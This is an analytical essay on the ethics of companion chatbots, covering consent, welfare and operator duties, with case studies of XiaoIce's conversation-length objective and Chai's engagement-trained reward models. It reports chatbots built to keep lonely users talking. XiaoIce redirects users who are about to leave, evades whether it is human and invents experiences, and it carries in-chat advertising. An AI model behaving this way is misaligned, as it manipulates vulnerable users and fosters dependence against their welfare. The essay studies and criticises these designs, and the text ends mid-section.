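# The ethics of commercial companion chatbots: consent, lonely users and the duties of operators

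## Companion chatbots, the business behind them, and the meaning of consent

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers, or that people use, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The user types or speaks, and a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations) composes the reply. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a very simple conversational program, at MIT between 1964 and 1966, and some of the students who tried it told it personal things. Such conversation is now a business. Companies provide it to tens of millions of people, some of them lonely, ill or very young, and often earn more when those people keep talking. People therefore dispute what users agree to, whether the product does them good, and what they can demand of the operator, the company that runs the service and decides how to train,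 market and change it.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

The conversation itself is the product of a companion chatbot, whereas people use an assistant to get something done, and a good assistant may well shorten the conversation. The philosopher Henry Shevlin's *All too human?* uses the term "Social AI" for conversational systems whose primary purpose is to meet social needs and which can typically sustain a relationship over many sessions. The term excludes tutoring and therapy programs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines AI companions as chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, often by adopting intimate social roles.

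Both definitions depend on the maker's purpose, so they leave out much of what people do with chatbots. Shevlin allows for this with a category of "indirect" use, in which people seek company from a system built for something else. This category may be the larger one. Legislators have also had to decide whether their definitions of a companion chatbot should cover general assistants.

Companion chatbots feel like company mainly because of three features: memory, a fixed persona and expressions of affection. A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations, so the operator stores notes about the user and adds them to the text from which the model composes its reply. The chatbot can then ask on Tuesday how Monday's interview went. The persona is a written description of a character, with a name, a temperament and a way of talking, that accompanies every message. It keeps the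 replies consistent and makes the memories seem to belong to someone. Some services let users design the character, others supply one ready-made, and some imitate a real person, living or dead. The operator can also easily have the chatbot say "I missed you today", although no part of the system spent the day waiting. These features work because people tell a friend from a stranger largely by shared history, a familiar voice and apparent regard.

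It is harder to say how far users believe the chatbot's regard for them is real. Shevlin separates "ironic" anthropomorphism, in which the user knowingly pretends, like a reader absorbed in a novel, from the sincere kind, in which the user really believes the system has feelings. He thinks many users' reports lean towards sincerity, but grants that attitudes vary a lot and that the evidence is thin. The difference matters because a user who is knowingly pretending has no false belief for a warning label to correct.

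### Who uses them, and for what

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on what pollsters ask. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that only 4% said they used chatbots for companionship, compared with 10% for emotional support or advice and 25% for fun. Among adults under 30, one in five sought emotional support. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in May, found that 35% had tried a companion app at least once, though only 8% called themselves frequent users.

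The same month, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". The label covered anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. About a fifth of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely. They make up roughly 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. So perhaps one American adult in twenty uses a chatbot for company, and about twice as many use one for emotional support. Most of the Elon group were not on specialist apps; 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around fictional personas.

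*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness than those who had not. Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both.

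Entertainment and curiosity come well ahead of loneliness among the reasons people give. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, found that only about 12% of 404 regular users had first come for companionship. But motives are mixed, and 38% of the Elon group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, while 39% had told it things they would not tell other people. Respondents praised a listener who is always available and does not judge, and one who was isolated by poor health relied on AI for all social needs. In the same group, 31% regarded the chatbot as a friend, 53% did not, and 24% said they would miss it a lot. The ethical worry is mostly about this last group and people like them, a minority of users who may well account for far more than their share of the hours.

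### How operators earn money

Operators earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, such as credits that users spend on virtual items. Few publish how much each source brings in. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company whose companion app is called Xingye in China and Talkie abroad, had to disclose this before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the first nine months of 2025 the app brought in $18.75 million, of which $11.19 million came from advertising, $6.60 million from subscriptions and $0.96 million from top-ups. It averaged about 20 million monthly active users, counted as devices and accounts, and 1.39 million people paid for something during the nine months. Over that period, advertising earned about 56 cents per monthly user, and paying users spent an average of about $5.40 each.

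Advertising income depends most directly on how long users spend in the app. MiniMax books most of this income when a user views or clicks an advertisement, so longer chats give it more chances to show them. The company told investors that it expected advertising to keep contributing as its user base and "engagement levels" expanded. Engagement means how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes or return visits. Paid extras work in much the same way, since each visit gives users another chance to spend.

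Subscription revenue is linked less closely to use. A flat monthly fee does not rise with use, and long conversations cost the operator money. At MiniMax, the computing needed to run its models made up more than 90% of the cost of sales. But the operator needs subscribers to renew, and frequent use helps because people seldom cancel something they open every evening. A free user with a daily habit is also a likely buyer of the premium version. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes a doubling of consumer-app revenue to $42.6 million to higher engagement and greater willingness to pay, though that total includes a video generator and other products as well as the companion app.

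An invented example shows how advertising and subscriptions give operators different incentives. Suppose Mara has moved to a new city, where she knows nobody, and starts using a companion chatbot. Each minute she chats costs the operator 0.1 cents in computing. Advertisements bring in 0.3 cents a minute, while a subscription without advertisements costs $10 a month. The operator can make the chatbot absorbing, in which case Mara uses it for 90 minutes a day but tires of it and leaves after four months, or moderate, in which case she uses it for 20 minutes a day and stays for a year.

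| Version | Total minutes | Profit from advertising | Profit from subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing, 4 months | 10,800 | $21.60 | $29.20 |
| Moderate, 12 months | 7,200 | $14.40 | $112.80 |

An operator funded by advertising should choose the absorbing version, because it earns from the time users spend in the app. One funded by subscriptions should choose the moderate version. This is an argument for subscriptions up to a point, but they also give the operator a reason to keep users from leaving. Suppose that Mara, using the moderate version, joins a choir in her sixth month, makes friends and thinks of cancelling. The persona tells her how empty its evenings will be, and she keeps the app for another six months, opening it for five minutes a week out of guilt. Those months are worth about 26 cents to an operator funded by advertising and almost $60 to one funded by subscriptions.

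None of this proves that any operator acts on the incentive. A company may hold back out of decency or fear of regulators and bad press. However, 27% of the Elon group said their chatbot sometimes wants to keep them talking.

### What informed consent would require

Informed consent is agreement given freely by a person who is able to judge, knows what they are agreeing to and can withdraw. The idea took its present form in medicine and research on human subjects, and ordinary purchases don't have to meet the full standard. The best argument for applying it to companion chatbots is that the standard should rise with the stakes, which are higher than in most everyday purchases because the product collects private information and may become someone's main source of comfort.

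Information is the condition operators most often claim to meet, usually by stating that the user is talking to an AI. That prevents users from mistaking the AI for a person, but not from believing that it cares, as 36% of the Elon group did about a system they knew to be artificial. To judge the product, a user would also need to know who can read the conversations, how the operator makes its money, whether it selects replies to prolong the chat, and what is known about the effects of heavy use. Only 31% of the group had a lot of trust that their conversations were private.

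A person with capacity can understand those facts and weigh them in a decision. Capacity comes in degrees and can lapse. Children have less of it, and so may people with dementia or psychosis. An adult who signed up in good health may be talking to the same persona two years later in the middle of a breakdown, which a single check at registration cannot catch. An operator that took capacity seriously would have to watch for signs of trouble during use, which means reading intimate conversations more closely and reducing users' privacy. The problem is significant, since Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use of AI.

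A person can consent freely to something they need. A patient with only one available treatment can still consent to it, and a lonely person can consent to a chatbot. Consent fails when someone exploits that need to get their agreement. Companion products carry a distinctive risk because the operator can sell through the same persona the user has grown fond of. At a minimum, operators should not use the persona to sell upgrades when the user is distressed, or to make the user responsible for its supposed feelings.

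Consent is also limited in scope. A user who agrees to friendly conversation has not thereby agreed to sexual role-play, the use of confidences to target advertisements, a rewrite of the chatbot's personality, or an A/B test, a live experiment in which the operator randomly gives users different versions and compares their behavior. The operator would need to ask about each of these separately, in words the user will read, and let the user refuse without losing the rest of the service.

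Consent must be possible to withdraw, and attachment can make that hard even when an app has a cancel button. MiniMax's subscriptions are payable upfront and non-refundable, but this ordinary commercial term is a smaller obstacle than attachment. Mara consented on the first day, when she had nothing to lose by leaving. By the time she understands what she agreed to, she has a confidant whose memory of her sits on the operator's servers. To be really free to leave, she would need to be able to quit without the chatbot pleading with her to stay, export or delete the history, and get decent notice before the operator alters or closes the service. Human friendships also become harder to leave, and nobody signs a form for those, but a friend is not usually a firm that measures which sentence makes people stay.

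### Three accounts of welfare

Even if Mara's consent were perfect, the chatbot might not be good for her, because people can consent to things that do them no good. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three families, a division familiar from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

On the hedonist account, welfare is pleasure and the absence of suffering. If Mara enjoys her evenings with the chatbot, they are good for her, even though the chatbot doesn't enjoy them. In the Elon group, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when stressed or upset, and a hedonist counts that as a benefit. But a hedonist also considers the rest of Mara's life, so pleasant evenings may be bad for her overall if they leave her lonelier at fifty.

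Preference theories identify welfare with getting what one wants. Operators will like this view because Mara keeps coming back and so presumably wants to, but her return is weak evidence that the chatbot is good for her. People return to things they wish they could give up, and many preference theorists count only the wants a person would keep on reflection and with the facts in hand. The chatbot can also meet Mara's wish to feel soothed but not a wish for somebody to care about her, even if she is convinced that it does. Asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% of the Elon group chose friends and family and 11% chose AI. A person who has given up on company may stop wanting it, and judging her welfare by her remaining wants would then wrongly suggest that she is doing well.

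Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and nearly every list includes friendship. Friendship requires mutual concern. Shevlin thinks it highly unlikely that present systems have conscious states, though he calls the foundation for such claims fragile. If he is right, Mara's chatbot cannot be her friend. One Elon respondent thought the chance to give was missing too, because "giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." Critics usually object that such lists reflect the tastes of whoever writes them. A more practical defense of the chatbot is that some people would otherwise spend the time alone, and for them the lack of friendship is no argument against the app.

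The theories agree surprisingly often. They all imply that the chatbot does good if it helps Mara cope until she finds the choir, and harm if it keeps her from the choir and makes her miserable. They differ on the case where she never joins, never misses it, and is content.

### Manipulation, vulnerability, duty of care and paternalism

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment instead of giving them reasons. It need not involve a lie. Telling Mara that cancelling will delete her chat history gives her a reason, but timing the same message for the hour when she is usually most upset is an attempt to bypass her judgment. Some emotional influence is legitimate, and it is often hard to tell from manipulation in a product whose appeal is emotional.

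A vulnerable user is someone who is easier to harm or exploit than most people because of age, illness, impaired judgment, grief or isolation. Vulnerability can be temporary, and it depends partly on who is dealing with the person. For example, a widower may manage his money shrewdly and still be easy to exploit through messages of love from a chatbot.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to the people one serves. How much it requires depends on what the operator can foresee and what it can change. Companion chatbot operators can foresee and change a lot, because they hold the conversations and control the replies. The duty does not require them to guarantee that users are happy.

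Paternalism means limiting a person's choices for that person's own good. A compulsory one-hour limit for competent adults would be paternalistic and would need a strong defense. Protecting users is not always paternalistic, though operators sometimes face that charge for any protection at all. A company that stops its persona from begging Mara to stay restrains its own conduct and leaves her free to talk all night.

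## XiaoIce and conversation length as the measure of success

Microsoft launched XiaoIce ("Little Ice") in China on 29 May 2014 with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. People could talk to it inside apps they already used, such as WeChat, and within 72 hours they had added it to 1.5 million group chats. Its makers wanted people to form lasting emotional ties with it, and they judged their success largely by how long each conversation lasted. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) proposed this measure for social chatbots in general, and *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) described how the team built XiaoIce around it.

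By July 2018 XiaoIce ran on more than 40 platforms in five countries and had 660 million "active users". Zhou and colleagues use "active" to mean subscribed, so the number may well include many people who added XiaoIce once and forgot about it.

In 2020 Microsoft turned the project into a separate company and kept an unspecified stake, GeekWire reported. Li Di, who had led the team and co-wrote both papers, became chief executive. The company then largely missed the boom in large language models. In an interview with the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, *独家对话“小冰之父* (2026), Li blames the controlling shareholder, who he says stopped the team from training such models in China in 2023. He also says he lost his post in 2024 while investigating corruption inside the company. By 2026 the company's main app had closed and most of the founding team had left. Li has since started another AI company,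 and now argues for managing a business by the ratio of its computing costs to its revenue.

### Chat as a sequence of decisions

Zhou and colleagues model a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a system that makes a series of choices and receives rewards. At each turn, XiaoIce encoded the state of the conversation, which included what both sides had said, the topic, the user's apparent mood and intent, and a stored profile with details such as age, gender and occupation. A top-level policy then selected one of 230 skills or the general chat module to produce the reply. The user's response provided a reward and a new state, and the process repeated until the user stopped.

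The designers wanted the policy with the highest expected reward, which they defined as the expected number of conversation-turns per session, or CPS. A turn is one message from the user together with the reply. If each turn earns one point, a session's total reward is its length, and the best policy is the one that makes the average session longest. The team estimated CPS by averaging the turns per session across conversations with millions of users over one to six months. The calculation did not include what people talked about or how they felt afterward.

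The team used the model as a guide rather than solving it as a single optimization problem. They worked by trial and error, mostly through A/B tests that compared versions on CPS and the number of active users, and also asked users what they thought of new features. One addition, which changed the subject when a conversation flagged, raised average CPS by half a turn in a month. Another, which gave XiaoIce a wider choice of replies, added the same amount in two weeks. Comments on users' photos doubled the length of conversations that contained images. A module for recognizing feelings had no significant effect on length, but active users in its test on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

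Conversation length also shaped the choice of individual replies. To train the program that ranked possible replies, people graded examples from 0 to 2. A reply got 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it would probably keep it going, and 2 if it was empathetic and likely to "drive the conversation". For a user who complains of stomach pain, "Exercise is good for your health" scores 0, a question about drinking hot water scores 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scores 2. Because the scale combines empathy and prolonging the chat, it has no suitable grade for a kind reply that sends someone to bed or to a doctor. For comments on photos, the team replaced human graders and computed the higher grades from how often users followed up. Chai, another companion operator, later took a related approach by training reward models on user behavior.

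### Twenty-three turns and twenty-nine hours

The first version of XiaoIce averaged 5 turns per session. By August 2016 the average had reached 23, and it was still 23 two years later. Zhou and colleagues give 14.6 for the best Alexa chatbots of the time and 9 for conversations between humans, a figure from their own user study. They present XiaoIce's lead over humans as an achievement. But human conversations are short partly because the other person has other things to do or gets tired of the subject, so a chatbot can easily have longer conversations than people do without being better company.

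The longest session on record, in China, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, about four a minute. The longest on the American version lasted 23 hours and 43 minutes, and the longest on the Japanese version just over 17 hours. The team checked with the users that no bot was typing for them. Shum and colleagues write that the high average and the long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives." That is a strange conclusion to draw from someone who apparently went more than a day without sleep. Few people would accept a 29-hour session at a slot machine as evidence that the casino benefits its customers. The XiaoIce session might have been a stunt, a manic episode or an unusually bad night for the user, and we cannot tell which from its length alone.

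### Engagement as revealed preference

Treating long sessions as evidence of value relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their statements are. Zhou and colleagues read CPS in this way, as a sign of users' "willingness to share time with XiaoIce". There is a decent case for this reading, since people could stop at any moment and had plenty of other things to do on their phones. Someone answering a survey may be careless or polite, whereas someone who talks for half an hour has given up that time. An operator that disregarded users' choices and decided for itself which conversations were good for them could also be accused of paternalism.

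However, a choice only reveals a preference among the available options. If a man has nobody to call at midnight, his chatting shows that he prefers XiaoIce to silence, but not by how much.

People can also state one preference and act on another within the same evening. Shum and colleagues reproduce a chat that a woman began at half past midnight by telling XiaoIce she was exhausted from waiting for a late train and wishing it good night. XiaoIce replied that it wasn't sleepy yet. It then proposed that they both go to bed, but when she said good night again, "seriously" this time, it remarked that it was nearly time for good morning and soon asked whether she ever felt lonely. The chat lasted 34 turns and 31 minutes, much of it about her wish for a boyfriend who would understand her. Shum and colleagues report that she felt much better by the end. That may be true, and a good talk can be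 worth half an hour of sleep, but a measure that counts turns would give the session the same score of 34 if it had only kept her awake.

The operator also influences the choices it treats as evidence. XiaoIce's topic manager watched for dull answers such as "OK" and "I see" and responded with a new subject. In one sample conversation, a man who is nervous about a singing contest says he is going to bed, as XiaoIce has just advised. XiaoIce replies that it will dream of its favorite singer, then sends him a song and offers to remind him about concert tickets. Zhou and colleagues say XiaoIce switched to the song in response to signs that he was "about to terminate the conversation". He liked the song and may have been glad he stayed. But if a system is built to notice when people are leaving and give them a reason to stay, the extra turns partly measure how well it keeps them talking.

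### Does a long average prevent gaming?

The makers knew that a bot can inflate its conversation length with replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which prompt the user to send another message. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging over months "eliminates many possibilities of gaming the metric", because people soon give up on a bot that talks like this. They add that useful skills such as booking tickets shorten a conversation today but build trust, which brings users back. Both points are sensible. A long average does reflect boredom, but the team didn't always wait for one, as in the two-week test.

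Conversation length does not detect dependence. Jonas, a hypothetical user, is 58, recently divorced, and usually opens a chatbot at ten in the evening. One version of the bot is very good at keeping him talking. The other asks on Monday about Piet, an old friend he has not spoken to in years, and on Tuesday helps him work out what to say. Jonas calls Piet on Wednesday, and they have dinner on Friday.

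| Evening | Turns with the bot that holds him | Turns with the bot that helps him call |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 | 40 |
| Tuesday | 45 | 12 |
| Wednesday | 50 | 0 (phones Piet) |
| Thursday | 45 | 8 |
| Friday | 60 | 0 (dinner with Piet) |
| Saturday | 60 | 0 |
| Sunday | 50 | 12 |
| Total | 350 in 7 sessions | 72 in 4 sessions |
| Turns per session | 50 | 18 |

The bot that keeps Jonas talking scores 50, more than twice XiaoIce's average, and the one that helps him scores 18. If he carries on in the same way for six months, the first bot will have had 182 sessions with him, still averaging 50. By then he may have stopped using the second because he spends his evenings with Piet, and that bot would then also score lower on the number of active users.

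The average conversation length can even exaggerate the effect of people like Jonas. Zhou and colleagues describe averaging over conversations, which gives more weight to users who have more of them. Suppose that 99 casual users each open the app twice a month for ten turns, while one user opens it twice a day for a hundred turns. The average session is then about 31 turns, although 99 of the 100 users never go beyond ten. A product team tracking that average would learn mostly about the one heavy user and would have good reason to look for more users like that.

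Helping Jonas raises the bot's score only insofar as it brings him back. The makers could extend their point about trust and say that he will be grateful for the help and return for years, and he might. But the bot would score worst if Piet replaced it entirely, even though that would be the best outcome for Jonas.

### The designers' ethical limits

In a frank section on ethics, Zhou and colleagues say that users should always control who has access to what they reveal. Their example is a man who missed a promotion and would happily tell his friends, but probably not his co-workers and certainly not telemarketers. Yet they describe with some pride how Rinna, the Japanese version of XiaoIce, sent people a grocery store's coupons when it detected a need in the conversation, with better results than ordinary advertising. In an example from Shum and colleagues, a user mentions being hungry.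 Rinna recommends a cookie, calls it its favorite, describes the coconut flavor, and prompts the user to ask for a coupon. A cheap cookie does little harm, but a user who consents to a chat has not consented to this kind of advertising.

The team also reused people's conversations with XiaoIce. By May 2018 it had stored more than 30 billion exchanges, and 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. The team removed personally identifiable information first, but few people who turned to XiaoIce for comfort would have guessed that they were also supplying material for its conversations with strangers.

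The designers' principle is that the user decides unless the system detects possible harm to the user or someone else. They ask whether this should still hold for a woman who is cutting herself off from the world by talking only with XiaoIce. They also worry that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, which no human can match, might give people unrealistic expectations and lead to addiction. They write that XiaoIce "can never replace a human companion" and should help users connect with each other. This is in tension with their paper's opening example of success, in which a young man gets to know XiaoIce over about two months and comes to prefer it whenever he needs someone to talk to.

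XiaoIce's safeguards were modest. A 30-minute timeout forced users to take small breaks during exceptionally long conversations. If someone tried to start a long session at 2 a.m., XiaoIce could suggest going to bed and trying again in the morning. Either the 29-hour record must predate the timeout, or short breaks do little to limit long conversations. Some legislators have since made break reminders compulsory. China has gone further with a policy against AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", in force since July 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

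Limits of this kind can work even when they conflict with the operator's commercial interests. Bars make money by selling drinks, but closing time still gets people home. Such limits work best against harms that come in extreme episodes, such as a night without sleep. Isolation builds up over ordinary evenings, none of which looks alarming. At the pace of the conversation about the late train, Jonas's 50 turns would take about 45 minutes, so the timeout would interrupt him once and he could then continue.

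The objective affected ordinary sessions as well as exceptional ones. It influenced how replies were graded, when the chatbot changed the subject, and which features the team kept. Every change made to lengthen conversations leaves more for the safeguards to limit, and each effective safeguard lowers the team's measure of its own success. It would make more sense to change the measure. An operator could, for instance, ask a sample of users a week later whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and reject features that lengthened chats but lowered the answers. Such surveys are slow and imperfect, and an attached user may answer too favourably. But they would at least let the team that helped Jonas call Piet count that as a success.

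### Does simulated affection deceive?

Zhou and colleagues insist that users should never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine. In the first conversation they print, a new user asks XiaoIce if it is human, and it replies that he will know after chatting with it more. When he asks whether it isn't an AI chatbot, it answers, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you." The first reply withholds the truth and makes it a reason to keep talking. He was probably not fooled for long, since he had evidently guessed and XiaoIce told him about its 200 skills a moment later. But XiaoIce kept inventing a life for itself. When he said some weeks later that a woman had turned him down, it claimed that someone had rejected it that day too.

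The woman with the late train, however, told XiaoIce that she knew it was a bot and was "still glad that you are here". If deception means giving someone a false belief, it is not obvious what she was deceived about.

Some critics think that affection of this sort deceives even people like her. Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), about robots for elderly people, argues that people want others to really care about them, and that a machine can seem to meet this want only if they forget what it is. Sherry Turkle, who observed children and old people with sociable robots for *Alone Together* (2011), described how that can happen even to someone who knows it is a machine. A machine that asks questions and appears to need us sets off responses that we developed for other people, and an explanation of how it works does not stop them. On this view, the product depends on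 the woman responding to it as she would to a person, even though she knows it isn't one.

The philosopher John Danaher gives the opposite answer in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). We cannot inspect our human friends' inner states either, so we judge that they care from how they consistently behave. If a machine behaved the same way, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. This seriously challenges the claim that simulated friendship must be fake, but it gives little support to calling XiaoIce a friend. A human friend's behavior is evidence of concern partly because we have no better explanation for it. We do have one for XiaoIce, because its makers published how they graded its replies. Its behavior, observed for long enough, would also count against it, since good friends sometimes end the conversation or tell you to call someone else, and a system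 tuned for CPS is unlikely to do either. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) treats a machine's concealment of capacities it has as worse than its display of feelings it lacks. By that standard, XiaoIce's claim to have been rejected is a smaller problem than its undisclosed ability to detect when users are about to leave.

Shevlin thinks it too hasty to call all such systems deceptive, since users may be knowingly pretending. Some of XiaoIce's fans may have been pretending too. *Much more than a chatbot* (Spencer, 2018), a feature published by Microsoft, describes a group who invited XiaoIce to dinner and ordered an extra meal in case it turned up. That sounds like a joke, but the feature also mentions love letters, which sound more serious. Shevlin suggests regularly reminding users that the system is not human and has no mind. The reminder that it has no mind matters because, in a study he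 cites, two-thirds of respondents at least partly agreed that ChatGPT was conscious.

Shevlin's other concerns do not depend on any false belief. People who get used to a partner that never challenges them and has no priorities of its own may become worse at dealing with friends who do. They may also take a companion's advice on what to buy without realizing that the advice has a commercial motive, as with Rinna's cookies. And where users want conversations that are bad for them in the long run, Shevlin sees a real conflict between autonomy and well-being that has to be settled case by case. XiaoIce's designers saw the same conflict when they asked about the woman who talks to nobody else. To settle her case, an operator would need to know whether talking to XiaoIce left her better or worse off, which CPS would not show because it measures only the length of conversations.

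## Chai and the training of chatbots on what keeps users talking

XiaoIce's designers used conversation length to judge versions of their chatbot. Chai Research went further and used it to train the system that picks each reply. William Beauchamp, a former quantitative trader, founded the company in 2021. Its app, Chai, lets people talk to characters that other users have made. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, a podcast interview from January 2025, Beauchamp recalls that nobody wanted his early bots for news and recipes. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users, who averaged 20 minutes on it. By the time of the interview, it had 1.4 million users a day and revenue of more than $22 million.

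*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains the training method and reports experiments on the app's users. The researchers state openly that they aimed to build chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". Retention is the share of users still using a product a given number of days after they started. The paper is unfinished in places, with a few results still given as "X%", but it includes all the main experiments.

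### Turning user behavior into a reward model

Chai started with GPT-J, a free language model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made the replies bland. The team then added a much smaller second model, called a reward model, to score possible replies.

A reward model learns from labeled examples. OpenAI had paid people to rank replies, but Irvine and colleagues thought this slow and expensive, and doubted that paid raters could easily judge how engaging a reply was. They took their labels from what users did next. Suppose that a conversation contains n replies from the chatbot. Reply number i then gets a label yᵢ:

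yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ n − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > n − K

A reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. The last K replies before the user left therefore count as failures, and all earlier ones count as successes.

The app has a retry button, which replaces a reply with a new one. Under a second rule, yᵢ is 0 if the user pressed the button and 1 if not. A third rule sets yᵢ to 1 only if the user kept writing and did not press the button.

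The reward model R learns to estimate the probability of a 1, given the reply and the conversation so far:

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, u₁, …, uᵢ, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here the u's are the user's messages and the r's are the chatbot's replies. Each time the user writes, the language model composes N candidate replies, and the system sends the one with the highest score:

r* = argmax R(r), taken over the N candidates

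Engineers call this best-of-N sampling. It selects among responses the language model might have generated anyway, without changing the model. The team usually set N to 4.

The labels cost almost nothing to collect. In a blog post about the project, Chai Research reported 14 million retries and 6 million ended conversations every day. Users who ended a conversation were marking the chatbot's last replies as bad, probably without knowing it. When Irvine and colleagues increased the training set from 62,000 examples to 24 million, the reward model's effect on conversation length grew to about 50%.

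### When good advice ends the conversation

One night Jonas, the divorced man who opens a chatbot at ten in the evening, has a conversation with six replies. In this example, K is 2.

| Reply | What the chatbot writes | Messages Jonas sends afterward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How was your day? | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | What went wrong at work? | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Your boss sounds unfair. | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Have you told anyone about it? | 2 | 1 |
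| 5 | You could ring Piet. He used to work there. | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Good. I hope he's in. | 0 | 0 |

After the fifth reply, Jonas writes that he will ring Piet now, and after the sixth he does. The fifth reply was probably the most useful thing the chatbot told him all week, but it gets the same label as a reply that bored him into leaving. One conversation would hardly affect a model trained on millions, but if people often leave after advice like this, the reward model will learn to give such advice low scores.

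A week later Jonas writes that he is having another bad evening. The language model generates four possible replies, and the reward model scores them. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Why don't you ring Piet and see if he's free? | 0.46 |
| That sounds like a miserable evening. | 0.61 |
| Try to get some sleep. It may look better tomorrow. | 0.28 |
| Do you think she ever really understood you? | 0.87 |

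The system sends Jonas the question about his former wife because it resembles earlier replies that people answered. Nobody at the company has decided that he should spend the night brooding over his divorce.

Selection can almost eliminate a kind of reply that the language model produces often. If a quarter of its candidates suggested ringing Piet and the reward model always ranked them below the rest, Jonas would see the suggestion only when all four candidates made it, which would happen once in 256 times. With 16 candidates, the number Beauchamp gave in 2025, it would happen about once in four billion times.

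Irvine and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of which kinds of replies the reward model favored, so nobody outside the company can say how often this happened. Questions may have done well. According to the description of MLST's *Blurring Reality*, a podcast episode that Chai paid for, AI trained to maximize engagement starts asking a question at the end of every message. However, small language models of that period often put users off by contradicting themselves, mixing up who was who, and wandering off the subject. A reward model that screens out such replies gives people a better product by almost any standard, and some of Chai's gains surely came from this.

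### What the live tests found

The company tested its reward models in A/B tests on the live app. The quick ones ran for about twelve hours and compared mean conversation length, or MCL. For a set D of conversations, each with |C| exchanges, this is simply the average:

MCL = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|

Chai's measure, average conversation length, is nearly the same as XiaoIce's conversation-turns per session, except that it leaves out conversations of more than 100 messages. On 25 October 2022 the app recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The team set the limit to keep these few from dominating the average. This was statistically reasonable, but it also excluded the day's 6,400 or so longest conversations, which an operator worried about dependence would want to look at first. If a new version had stretched someone's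 chats from 90 messages to 900, those chats would have dropped out of the average.

In the most informative test, which lasted 30 days, the team randomly assigned new users to four groups of at least 10,000. Three groups got reward models trained on different labels, and the fourth got none. People could still pick any character, so they had no visible sign of which group they were in. The figures below are changes relative to the group without a reward model.

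| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 1,000 of 10,000 people in the comparison group had come back on day 30, about 1,300 of 10,000 would have come back with the best reward model. Irvine and colleagues did not give the actual numbers. The retention figures also have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the second and third reward models may not really differ.

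Training on continuation lengthened conversations far more than training on retries, but training on retries improved retention about twice as much. Apparently the replies that prompt one more message tonight are not quite the same as those that bring users back next month. This may be because people will answer a provocative question even when they find the conversation tiresome, while a reply they don't want to replace may end the chat on good terms. That is only a guess, and the retry rates don't confirm or rule this out, since all three models lowered them by about the same amount.

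Retention is a better measure than conversation length, since a trick that annoys users will eventually lower it. But neither measures users' welfare. Irvine and colleagues call retention the figure that "commercial entities will often aim to optimise", which is a commercial reason to care about it. A user who returns on day 30 may enjoy the app, may have been helped through a bad month, or may have tried to stop and been unable to.

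Chai's app asked users for a star rating on 5% of replies, and they gave the maximum of four stars 84% of the time. A reward model trained to predict a four-star rating raised conversation length by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error, while one trained to predict at least three stars raised it by 9.8%. So the ratings carried some information, mostly about which replies were bad. But users rated individual messages moments after reading them, not their time on the app as a whole.

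### Blending and faster experiments

In a follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried a cheap alternative to large models. For each reply, the system picked one of three small language models at random. Because every model read the whole conversation, including the other two's replies, the result seemed to combine their strengths. Over 30 days, the team compared this blend with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model about seven times the size of all three together.

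They wrote R(k) for a group's retention on day k and E(t) for its engagement, here the share of the group that was active around time t. They then divided each figure by that of a comparison group, C, which used one of the small models alone:

retention ratio = R(k) / R_C(k), and engagement ratio = E(t) / E_C(t)

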